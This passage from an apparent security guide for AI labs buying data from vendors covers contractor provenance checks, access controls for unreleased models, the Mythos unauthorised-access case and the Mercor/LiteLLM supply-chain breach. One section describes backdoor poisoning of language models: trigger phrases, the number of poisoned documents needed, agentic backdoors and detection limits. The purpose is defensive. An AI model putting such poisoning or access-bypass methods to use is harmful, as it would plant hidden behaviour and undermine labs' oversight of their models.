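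A working log is better evidence of how a task was written than the finished text. It shows whether a draft grew over three hours, with corrections, or arrived in a single paste, although a patient contractor can still retype a chatbot's answer. The best check is probably a short conversation in which the contractor explains why the task has the solution it does. Lab C could ask for ten of these conversations among its 60 traced items.

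The vendor's policy on AI use also affects how accurate the records are. Nine of the 44 researchers learned of AI use because workers volunteered the information. If a vendor dismisses everyone who admits to using AI, contractors will write "none" in the AI tools field. A vendor that allows some uses, such as correcting grammar, and asks contractors to declare them will probably get more accurate records.

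### What a few poisoned items can do

A contractor or intruder might also alter data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

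The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

A second experiment used data closer to what vendors sell. The team fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned models also did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests, so a lab that ran only those tests would probably miss the backdoor.

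Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a possible route for such an attack, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning public websites. Anthropic argues that the findings are of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting material into a training set. This is less reassuring with vendors, because their contractors write data that a lab has already agreed to buy.

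The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But developers usually add vendor data late in training, so there may be less clean training afterwards to weaken any backdoor it introduced.

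*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a command the attacker chose. The backdoors survived three further stages of clean training, but the attack poisoned 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the earlier experiment, that would be about 600 times the amount of text in the 250 poisoned documents.

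*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier attacks that planted backdoors through preference data, which vendors also sell. None of these experiments used an RL environment with a tampered grader, so they don't show how many tampered graders it would take to plant a backdoor.

A tracing audit is a weak defence against poisoning. If an attacker plants 250 poisoned tasks in a delivery of 50,000, a random sample of 60 has only a 26% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. If the attacker is a verified contractor who personally wrote the poisoned tasks, the reviewer will find a real person, a valid contract and a complete log for each one.

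Provenance is more useful once somebody has found a poisoned task, because the lab can pull every other task from the same account. A vendor can also limit how many tasks one account contributes to a batch. If the limit is 50, an attacker needs five accounts to plant 250 tasks in one batch, and each account has to pass an identity check.

Labs can also look for backdoors in the finished model, but the methods are still experimental. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 deliberately poisoned models for testing whether a method can recover the hidden trigger. It is meant partly for cases where the attacker has deleted the poisoned data, which is a good reason for a lab to keep its own signed copy of every delivery. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* favours limiting what an agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. This defence works even if the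 lab never finds the poisoned data.

### Which rules bind the lab and which bind the vendor

The EU's AI Act makes the lab responsible for disclosing information about training data. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the European Commission as saying that all providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format for this summary, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Spanish government site datos.gob.es (2025).

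The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. That month, it sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

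California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include whether they bought or licensed any of the data, whether it contains personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. If a vendor's contractors secretly use chatbots, a lab could unknowingly publish an incomplete answer about synthetic data.

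The agencies' May 2025 guidance is advisory and addresses both suppliers and users of data. It suggests that buyers consider requiring formal certification that data is free from known compromised material. Because the certification covers only "known" material, a vendor that has never checked its data could honestly sign it, so a lab should ask the vendor to describe the checks behind it.

The Data & Trust Alliance's standards are voluntary as well. Version 1.0.0 has 22 fields, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, an unofficial guide to the standards. IBM helped write them and tested them in its own process for clearing data. The standards body OASIS took them up in 2025 under a plan announced that March (OASIS, 2025), with support from companies including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft. It released a draft specification in May 2026 and set a deadline of 12 June for public comments (*Invitation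 to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

| Rule or standard | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Law | The lab |
| California's AB 2013 | Law | The lab |
| *AI Data Security* guidance | Advice | Nobody |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards, now with OASIS | Voluntary standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

None of the four requires an ordinary data vendor to keep a record for each task. A vendor can't reliably reconstruct a working log afterwards, so a lab that wants those records, and the right to trace a sample of them, has to write both into the contract before work begins.

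## Controlling a vendor's access to unreleased models

Provenance checks cover the data a vendor sends to a lab. Some projects also require the lab to give the vendor access to an unreleased model.

### Why a vendor may need a snapshot

If a lab wants to use contractors' comparisons to correct the mistakes of the model it is training, the answers they compare should come from that model, because an older one makes different mistakes. A contractor might see two answers from the same snapshot, or one from this week's snapshot and one from last week's.

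Task writers need a snapshot of the unreleased model because success rates measured on an older model may not hold for the new one. Suppose a released model solves a task in 2 of 64 attempts, about the lowest rate buyers want, while the lab's new snapshot solves it in 50 of 64. A vendor that tested only on the released model would deliver a task that the lab would probably discard.

Public models are good enough for most testing, so a sensible vendor uses them first and asks for the unreleased snapshot only when its tasks are nearly finished. Running a public model on a new task can expose a missing file, a grader that crashes, or instructions that make no sense. It will also reveal some ways of cheating the grader, although a stronger model may find others.

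The lab can also run the last test itself. Tarnholm could send Lab C 500 finished tasks and get back a success rate for each one, without seeing any answers. But a success rate of zero may mean that the task is hard or that the grader is broken, and Tarnholm would have to read some failed attempts to find out which. Lab C could send a few on request.

Labs publish very little about which vendors use unreleased models. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models, but doesn't describe what they do. According to Landymore of the news site Futurism, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that contract work had given them permission to use Anthropic's technology for evaluating models. Since so little is public, a reviewer should ask the lab's researchers what they need from the vendor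 that a public model can't provide.

The answer should decide the form of access:

| Form of access | What the vendor gets | Suitable work | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab runs the tests | Success rates | Final check of finished tasks | Hints of the model's ability |
| Workspace hosted by the lab | Answers on a screen | Comparing and rating answers | Whatever people photograph or remember |
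| Key on the vendor's systems | Answers in bulk | Repeated automated tests | Stored answers, and a key an intruder can use |
| Weights on the vendor's servers | The whole model | Hardly any data work | Permanent loss of the model |

### What a vendor can lose

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the lab can neither see the requests nor stop them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture as well. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Training a model costs far more, with a reported $78 million for GPT-4.

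The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, so a lab has some chance of noticing while someone copies them, but it can't get the copy back afterwards. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

RAND also notes that most uses of a model don't require full read access to its weights, so a lab can keep the weights behind an interface that resists copying. A data vendor can rate answers and measure success rates through an interface, and would need a very unusual reason to ask for the weights themselves.

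Access through an interface carries smaller risks, and the lab can switch it off, though that doesn't undo any disclosure. A rival that sees a few dozen answers may learn that the lab's next model can do something the rival's can't. Sometimes even the model's name or existence is secret.

An outsider can also misuse the model. A snapshot may be more dangerous than the released version because the lab may not have finished training it to refuse harmful requests or added filters around it.

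Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic had earlier accused three other Chinese developers of similar campaigns. The smallest, which it attributed to DeepSeek, involved just over 150,000 exchanges.

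These campaigns targeted Claude generally, and the report doesn't mention data vendors. But an unreleased snapshot would be a more attractive target, because a successful copy could reach the market at about the same time as the original.

The lab's methods can leak as well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's earlier report, points out that some valuable techniques can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Experts who took part in the study thought attackers at every level of ability could feasibly exploit people in this way. A contractor who rates answers sees little of how a lab trains its models, but one who works with successive snapshots for months can see which skills are improving and how fast.

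### Who may use the model, and from where

Suppose 40 of Tarnholm's 2,000 contractors and staff work on Lab C's project. Each of the 40 should have a named account and a second login step, such as a physical security key. If they all share one password, Lab C can't tell who sent a harmful request, and it can't remove one person without locking out the other 39. Automated tests need an account too, with a named employee responsible for it.

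Lab C should then check permission at the model for every request. A login page on Tarnholm's platform isn't enough, because someone who finds another route to the model bypasses it. The check has to confirm that the account is active, that its project includes the requested snapshot, that the end date hasn't passed, and that some quota remains. If any of these conditions fails, the system rejects the request.

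It should also give the same refusal whether the snapshot is off limits or doesn't exist. Otherwise, an outsider could try a list of likely names and learn from the error messages which models the lab is developing.

Each permission should cover one snapshot, one project and a fixed period. Engineers often find it easier to issue a key that opens everything on a server or always connects to the newest version. With such a key, Tarnholm's access would grow every time Lab C trained a better model, without anyone deciding that it should. An end date helps because people rarely remember to withdraw access that is no longer needed. If a project overruns, someone has to request an extension, which is a small nuisance but gives the lab a chance to check whether the vendor still needs the snapshot.

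The contractor's device matters because the unreleased model's answers end up on it. A home laptop may contain malware that steals passwords, or a vendor's time-tracking program whose screenshots would pass those answers to a fourth party.

Lab C could send out laptops that it or Tarnholm manages. At an assumed $1,500 each, 40 laptops would cost $60,000, which is affordable on a contract worth several hundred thousand dollars a quarter. Laptops for all 2,000 people would cost $3 million, which is a good reason to keep the group small. A workspace that runs on the lab's own servers is usually cheaper. It can block downloads and copying, and send only an image of the answers to the contractor's screen. Neither arrangement stops someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

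### Setting a quota

A quota limits the damage when somebody gets past these checks. Tarnholm wants to run Lab C's snapshot 64 times on each of 500 tasks, repair the tasks, and then repeat the whole test:

500 tasks × 64 attempts × 2 rounds = 64,000 runs

Lab C caps runs at 70,000 over 30 days, which leaves 6,000 for runs that crash. The cap averages about 2,300 runs a day, or 1,750 for each of the 40 accounts over the 30 days.

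An intruder who steals one password could then make at most 1,750 runs, or 2.5% of the total. A program that queried the model nonstop would soon reach the daily limit, and Lab C would get a warning that day instead of discovering the problem in its bill at the end of the month.

The total cap matters more than the limit per account. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, so a limit of 1,750 per account would not have stopped a typical one. But under a total cap of 70,000 exchanges a month, the operators would have needed 34 years to collect 28.8 million.

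That comparison counts each run as one exchange, but a run often involves many. In an RL environment, a model may send 50 requests in one attempt as it opens files, edits them and checks the result. At that rate, Tarnholm's 64,000 runs would involve 3.2 million exchanges, close to the 3.4 million in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Legitimate testing could therefore leave a vendor with enough material to interest someone who wants to copy the model.

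Lab C should cap the number of requests and the volume of text, as well as the number of runs. It should keep the full transcripts on its own systems and give Tarnholm only what it needs to repair the tasks. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, Lab C may want to withhold that reasoning, which is probably more useful than the answer alone for training another model to imitate it.

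Spreading the attempts evenly is also unrealistic. A computer might run 32,000 attempts overnight, but a limit of 2,300 a day would stretch that to two weeks. Lab C could raise the limit for two scheduled test periods and keep it low the rest of the time. Most of the quota would then go to the account that runs the automated tests, and people who only read the results might need 20 or 30 runs each.

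A cap on volume won't catch an intruder or a rival who needs only a few answers, so the lab has to look at what people ask the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious software vulnerabilities overnight and had working exploits by morning. Under Lab C's quota, that request might count as one run. A rival could also learn a good deal from 100 well-chosen questions.

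### Logs and leavers

Lab C should keep its own log of every request, including the account, time, project, snapshot and whether the system allowed it. If only Tarnholm has the log, an intruder who controls Tarnholm's systems may be able to delete it, and Lab C will learn of a problem only when Tarnholm chooses to report it.

Lab C should review refused requests closely. A single request for a snapshot outside an account's project may be a typo, but requests for 30 different names in an hour look like guessing. Lab C should also read a random sample of allowed requests to find any that don't fit the account's project. For example, an account on a spreadsheet project has no obvious reason to ask for help with a browser exploit or with building a website.

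People often leave data projects, and a vendor may be slow to close their accounts, as QuesTek was. The lab can protect itself by making access expire unless someone renews it. Every Friday, for example, Tarnholm would send Lab C a list of the 40 people still on the project. Anyone missing from the list would lose access that evening, and if Tarnholm forgot to send the list, all 40 people would. A forgotten account would stay open for at most a week. When Tarnholm dismisses someone, it should tell Lab C within the hour.

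Lab C should also be able to disconnect every vendor at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that foreign military intelligence users could obtain them. The Standard reports that Anthropic responded by disabling access to the models worldwide. A lab in that position needs to know everywhere a vendor can reach a model, and may need to know which country each contractor works in.

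### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes it hard to doubt that they had access to something.

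According to reports, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, and the group then guessed the model's online address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces the group's knowledge of that pattern to information that hackers had taken from Mercor. The Next Web mentions only that the group was familiar with Anthropic's addresses.

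Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments." It confirmed the investigation to CBS News on 22 April and said it had not detected any breach beyond the vendor environment or any compromise of its own systems. This leaves open whether outsiders used Mythos, because someone can use a model through a vendor's account without compromising the lab's systems.

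Anthropic's statement doesn't name the vendor or say whether the vendor had permission to use Mythos. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials, but outsiders don't know what those credentials were supposed to give access to. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group may have reached other unreleased models too. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, and no later report seems to have settled these points.

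The group reportedly stuck to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. The Next Web describes its members as curious, and Tom's Hardware says they were trying not to attract Anthropic's attention; both may be true. A lab would have missed this activity if it watched only for cyberattacks, but could have noticed two weeks of unexplained requests by comparing each account's use with its assigned project.

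If the reports are right, the group got in because a login that was valid for one purpose also worked for another. Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorisation establishes what that person may do. The contractor could legitimately pass authentication, but a system that also checked whether the contractor's project included Mythos would have refused access, even if the group had known the exact address.

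An unpublished address may slow an outsider down, but a lab should set permissions on its unreleased models as if every address were public. Engineers choose names that follow a pattern to help colleagues find things, so anyone who has seen five names can often guess the sixth. A long random address would be practically impossible to guess, but it would still turn up in browser histories, chat messages and screenshots. Anyone who saw it there could use it, and the lab couldn't cut off one of those people without changing the address for everybody.

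David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing access in a given month, the chance that at least one would do so is 86% with 2,000 people and 4% with 40. The one in 1,000 rate is a guess, but the gap between the two groups would be large at any similar rate. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have breached the model.

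### What the rules ask

Most published rules on securing unreleased models are about the weights. Much of this thinking comes from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report from a co-author's company, the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and the report identifies 38 ways they might get in. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in its summary that one of these is a vendor's access to critical systems.

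But RAND's levels measure protection against theft of the weights. The report describes misuse of legitimate interfaces as important but outside its scope. Such misuse is the main risk with a data vendor. A lab could meet a high RAND level even if a vendor's 40 contractors shared one password to the lab's newest model snapshot.

The 2026 sequel is more useful here because it covers knowledge that leaks through people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five further levels for protecting a lab's methods. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Tarnholm could apply this by hiding the success rates from the people who rate answers, and by withholding the client's name from both the raters and the people who see those rates.

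Level 3 of the sequel adds formal data classification, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. A data vendor could probably manage that for a small project. Levels 4 and 5 include shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel, which are hardly compatible with contractors who work from home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. A lab that mentions a level to its vendors should therefore say which asset it applies to.

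The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet that duty. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, review that access at least every six months, and harden the interfaces through which the weights could leak. The chapter also calls for background checks on contractors who might obtain the weights. This probably doesn't cover contractors who only read an unreleased model's answers.

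California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They must also report to the state any unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The Mythos incident, as the press described it, involved neither stolen weights nor any injury, so Anthropic probably did not have to report it under that provision.

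Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, also from RAND, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of standards, including SOC 2, ISO 42001 and RAND's 2024 report, and differed in the controls they planned and in when stronger security would apply. Under its policy as of 2025, Anthropic was expected to document how models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. That is the right question to ask about a data vendor. Labs revise these documents often, so a reviewer should check whether the current version still includes this commitment.

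Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to make developers take security more seriously, based on 17 interviews and a study of security rules in other American industries:

| Approach | How someone checks | What happens after a failure | Security achieved, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law for high-risk developers | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | Rising penalties, then suspension of operations | High |
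| Authorisation for federal use | Outside assessor and regular scans | Loss of federal authorisation | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside assessor and regular scans | Loss of the certificate, made public | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Commercial consequences only | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and three of the four approaches don't yet exist for AI. RAND expects the strictest one to cost the industry the most. All four are aimed at developers, so they would affect a data vendor only if the standards required developers to control their suppliers' access.

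A clause in the US Defense Department's purchasing rules requires contractors to protect sensitive defence information. The arrangement resembles a lab's relationship with its vendors. The buyer knows what it is handing over, so it sets the security requirements and writes them into the purchase. A lab can do the same without a new law before it gives a vendor access to a snapshot of an unreleased model.

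## What happened in the Mercor breach

The intruders got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect applications to AI models. LiteLLM's makers ran a security scanner called Trivy in the automated system that builds and publishes their software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say they believe that attackers had compromised Trivy and that the tampered scanner could read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish new versions.

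Attackers used those credentials to put two poisoned versions of the library on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and PyPI blocked both about 40 minutes later. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release to 27 March, but Mercor told contractors that the intruder had access from 24 March, which fits only LiteLLM's date.

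LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, according to The Next Web. That averages roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes, although many of those would have fetched older versions. The two poisoned versions searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. One of them ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

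FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that after the company told PyPI about the problem, hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion and someone using the project owner's account closed it. A security team looking for a clear warning that afternoon might have struggled to find one.

Mercor's breach notice of 25 June, posted on a Massachusetts government website, says the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach* reports that Mercor confirmed the incident to staff by email on 31 March. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder may have had access for about six days. LiteLLM's problem was public on 24 March.

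The notice describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy better. Mercor hasn't said publicly which credentials the malware took or what each one gave access to. It says it gave every customer findings specific to that customer, so a lab that used Mercor should have a fuller account than outsiders.

### Who says how much the intruders took

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed the theft and published samples. According to press coverage cited by Nolan, the samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though security researchers think it was working with TeamPCP, the group they blame for the LiteLLM attack.

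| Claim | Who makes it | What Mercor has said |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 TB in total | Lapsus$ | No figure |
| 939 GB of source code | Hackers; court filings | No figure |
| 211 GB user database | Hackers; court filings | No figure |
| About 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents | Hackers; court filings | No figure |
| More than 40,000 people affected | A lawsuit filed on 1 April | "Very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
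| Customer information exposed | Press reports, unconfirmed in April | "Very limited" impact |

The court filings add little support to the hackers' figures. Hausfeld, a law firm that sued Mercor on 21 April, attributes the account on its *Mercor Data Breach* page to public reporting and earlier lawsuits. VPNCentral's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* had already noted that the three storage figures seemed to come from the attackers. A number that appears in both a news story and a complaint may therefore come from the same claim.

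The figure of 40,000 people has a similar weakness. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* traces it to a complaint that Lisa Gill filed the day after Mercor confirmed the incident and almost three months before Mercor announced the end of its investigation. Neither Mercor nor any regulator appears to have confirmed the number since.

However, Mercor's wording doesn't rule it out, since a company could fairly call 40,000 out of five million (0.8%) a very limited subset. The claimed volume of recordings is also compatible with a limited theft. By Nolan's rule of thumb of 1,000 hours of video per terabyte, three terabytes would hold about 9,000 interviews of 20 minutes each. Heavier compression could fit several times as many, but they would still cover only a small share of Mercor's experts.

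Mercor also says that no employee data was affected. If the Slack samples are genuine, this presumably means personnel records, since employees wrote the Slack messages. Those messages could matter to a lab even if it kept its finished data on its own platform, because project managers discuss clients in chat. One press account later reported that whoever guessed the address of Claude Mythos Preview used information from this breach.

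### How the customers responded

Meta reacted most strongly, pausing its work with Mercor. *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of a WIRED story, cites two sources who described the pause as indefinite. A Meta spokesperson confirmed it later in April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended the relationship after a security review.

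OpenAI investigated without stopping its projects. It said the breach did not affect its users' data, but it was checking whether its proprietary datasets had leaked. The Next Web wrote on 4 April that the breach had triggered an investigation at Anthropic, which had not commented publicly on its exposure.

In its June statement, Mercor said that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months. That claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or as a customer. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta, as customers in July.

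Investors stayed interested too. Dina reports that Mercor was in early talks in July at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation the previous October. According to Dina, Mercor said it had at least one term sheet at that level. Mercor's $614 million in revenue for the first half of 2026 also suggests that demand held up, although almost half of that period was before the breach.

Labs may have kept buying from Mercor because it fixed its security weaknesses, or because few competitors could replace thousands of specialists at short notice. The sales figures would be the same either way, so another lab shouldn't treat them as evidence that Mercor is secure.

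### The lawsuits

HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions by contractors in one California federal court in April. By 23 April the total was at least seven, according to PYMNTS, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

Some of the claims are about Mercor's ordinary business more than the intrusion. Plaintiffs say that Mercor shared data from monitoring contractors' computers with clients, used interview recordings to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. If the last claim is right, the labs would also have a provenance problem. Mercor told the Journal that it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" and complies with all relevant laws.

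Two of the reported suits name other companies besides Mercor. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a Texas case against Mercor, the compliance start-up Delve and the company behind LiteLLM. Bloomberg Law describes a proposed class action by five applicants and workers against the same three companies.

Many of these plaintiffs may never get a public trial. ClaimsHero, a law firm seeking clients, says that Mercor's agreement with contractors sends disputes to private arbitration. In June, Mercor asked the judge to enforce such a requirement in a separate Texas case about whether contractors count as employees (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If judges grant the same request in the breach cases, contractors would probably have to bring their claims one by one. Applicants who never signed the agreement might be in a better position. No court appears to have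 ruled on the breach claims yet.

### Which certifications Mercor held

It isn't publicly clear whether Mercor had a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate in March 2026. Its June statement and breach notice mention neither. Bloomberg Law's summary of the lawsuit calls Delve one of Mercor's vendors, but Mercor has said it was not a Delve customer. The certifications reportedly obtained through Delve belonged to LiteLLM.

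The breach is therefore poor evidence for or against SOC 2. Nobody can say that a clean report failed to protect Mercor's clients without knowing whether Mercor had one and which systems it covered. A lab considering Mercor now should ask for the report whose audit period includes March 2026 and check how Mercor's managers and the auditor describe the incident.

### Which controls could have stopped it

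An intruder had to complete several steps, and a different control could have stopped each one. Auditors test the controls a vendor lists, so the answers in the last column could vary between SOC 2 reports. We include the step between data stores because we assume the hackers' account of what they took is roughly right.

| Step | Control that could have stopped or contained it | Would a SOC 2 Type II audit normally test it? |
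|---|---|---|
| Attackers steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials | At LiteLLM: a fixed version of the scanner, short-lived credentials, separate build stages | Not in Mercor's audit; in LiteLLM's, only if LiteLLM listed them |
| Mercor installs a poisoned version | Pinned versions; a delay before upgrades | Rarely |
| Malware collects credentials and sends them out | Few credentials on each machine; outbound traffic only to approved addresses | Partly: key storage and firewalls, but seldom outbound rules |
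| Intruder logs in with stolen credentials | Narrow credentials that expire within hours; replacement after any warning | Partly: whether the vendor kept to its own schedule |
| Intruder moves between data stores | Separate accounts and keys for each client and type of data | Access rights, yes; separation between clients, only if listed |
| Intruder downloads data over several days | Alerts on unusual reading or copying | Whether alerts exist, but not whether they would catch this |
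| Old recordings and identity documents are still there | Shorter retention | Usually only if the report covers confidentiality or privacy |

Pinning means fixing the exact version of every package a program uses, so that a new release isn't installed until someone approves it. LiteLLM says its ready-made server image wasn't affected because its packages were pinned. Mercor hasn't explained how it installed a poisoned version. Judging by LiteLLM's list of affected users, Mercor probably either upgraded LiteLLM without pinning a version or used another package that installed it.

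A SOC 2 auditor could easily miss this weakness. To test change management, auditors often sample changes made by the vendor's own programmers and check that a second person approved each one. A build that automatically fetches a newer library may leave no change record for them to sample.

QuesTek and Prog Leasing both had exceptions for late security fixes. A vendor that always installs the newest version would do well on that test, but it would have been exposed on 24 March. Dholakia and Jaff are adding a waiting period before LiteLLM upgrades its own packages. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the compromised versions, which were available for 40 minutes. The vendor would still need a way to install an urgent fix sooner, after someone has reviewed it.

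Short-lived credentials would have helped at the next stage. If a vendor replaces its keys every 90 days and an intruder steals one at a random point in that cycle, the chance that the vendor replaces it within six days is 6 in 90, or about 7%. An auditor who checked the schedule would find no exception. A key that expires after an hour gives the intruder much less time, but only if the vendor also cleans the infected machine. Otherwise, the version of the malware that ran with every Python program could have stolen the new keys as they arrived.

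LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine immediately. Mercor's list of improvements since the breach includes regular replacement of all credentials, tighter network controls, and an audit of all the outside software it uses. The list doesn't show which of these Mercor already did in some form before March.

Keeping clients' data separate limits the damage from a leaked key. If Tarnholm keeps the rubrics of all three of its labs in one store with one key, a single theft exposes all three. Giving each lab its own store and key helps only if no single server holds all the keys. A reviewer can test this by picking one server and asking Tarnholm to list the credentials on it and what each one opens. SOC 2 auditors check who has access to what, but they have no particular reason to treat two clients of the same vendor as rivals.

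Spread over six days, four terabytes is about 8 megabytes a second, which might not stand out at a company that handles interview video all day. An alert on a service account that suddenly reads thousands of old interviews would be more likely to catch the copying than an alert on total traffic. Mercor has since added round-the-clock monitoring and continuing penetration tests by outside researchers. A lab could ask for the results of a test in which the researchers start with one stolen key and try to copy data without setting off an alarm.

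Deleting recordings sooner reduces what an intruder can steal, though it doesn't keep intruders out. Suppose Tarnholm collected its 40,000 interview recordings evenly over two years. If it had deleted each rejected applicant's recording after 90 days, it would hold about 4,700 of those and the 2,000 from its contractors, or 83% fewer recordings in total. An auditor wouldn't necessarily push Tarnholm to do this, even in a report that covers privacy, because the auditor largely tests whether Tarnholm follows its own retention policy, which may allow it to keep recordings for years.

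## How contracts and audits change after a vendor breach

When a vendor reports a breach, its customers have to act before anyone knows what the intruder took, and they may have less than an hour. The security firm Wiz traced two cases from autumn 2026 in which companies' keys to AI models leaked through a platform they used. In both, someone tried the stolen keys within 30 minutes, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

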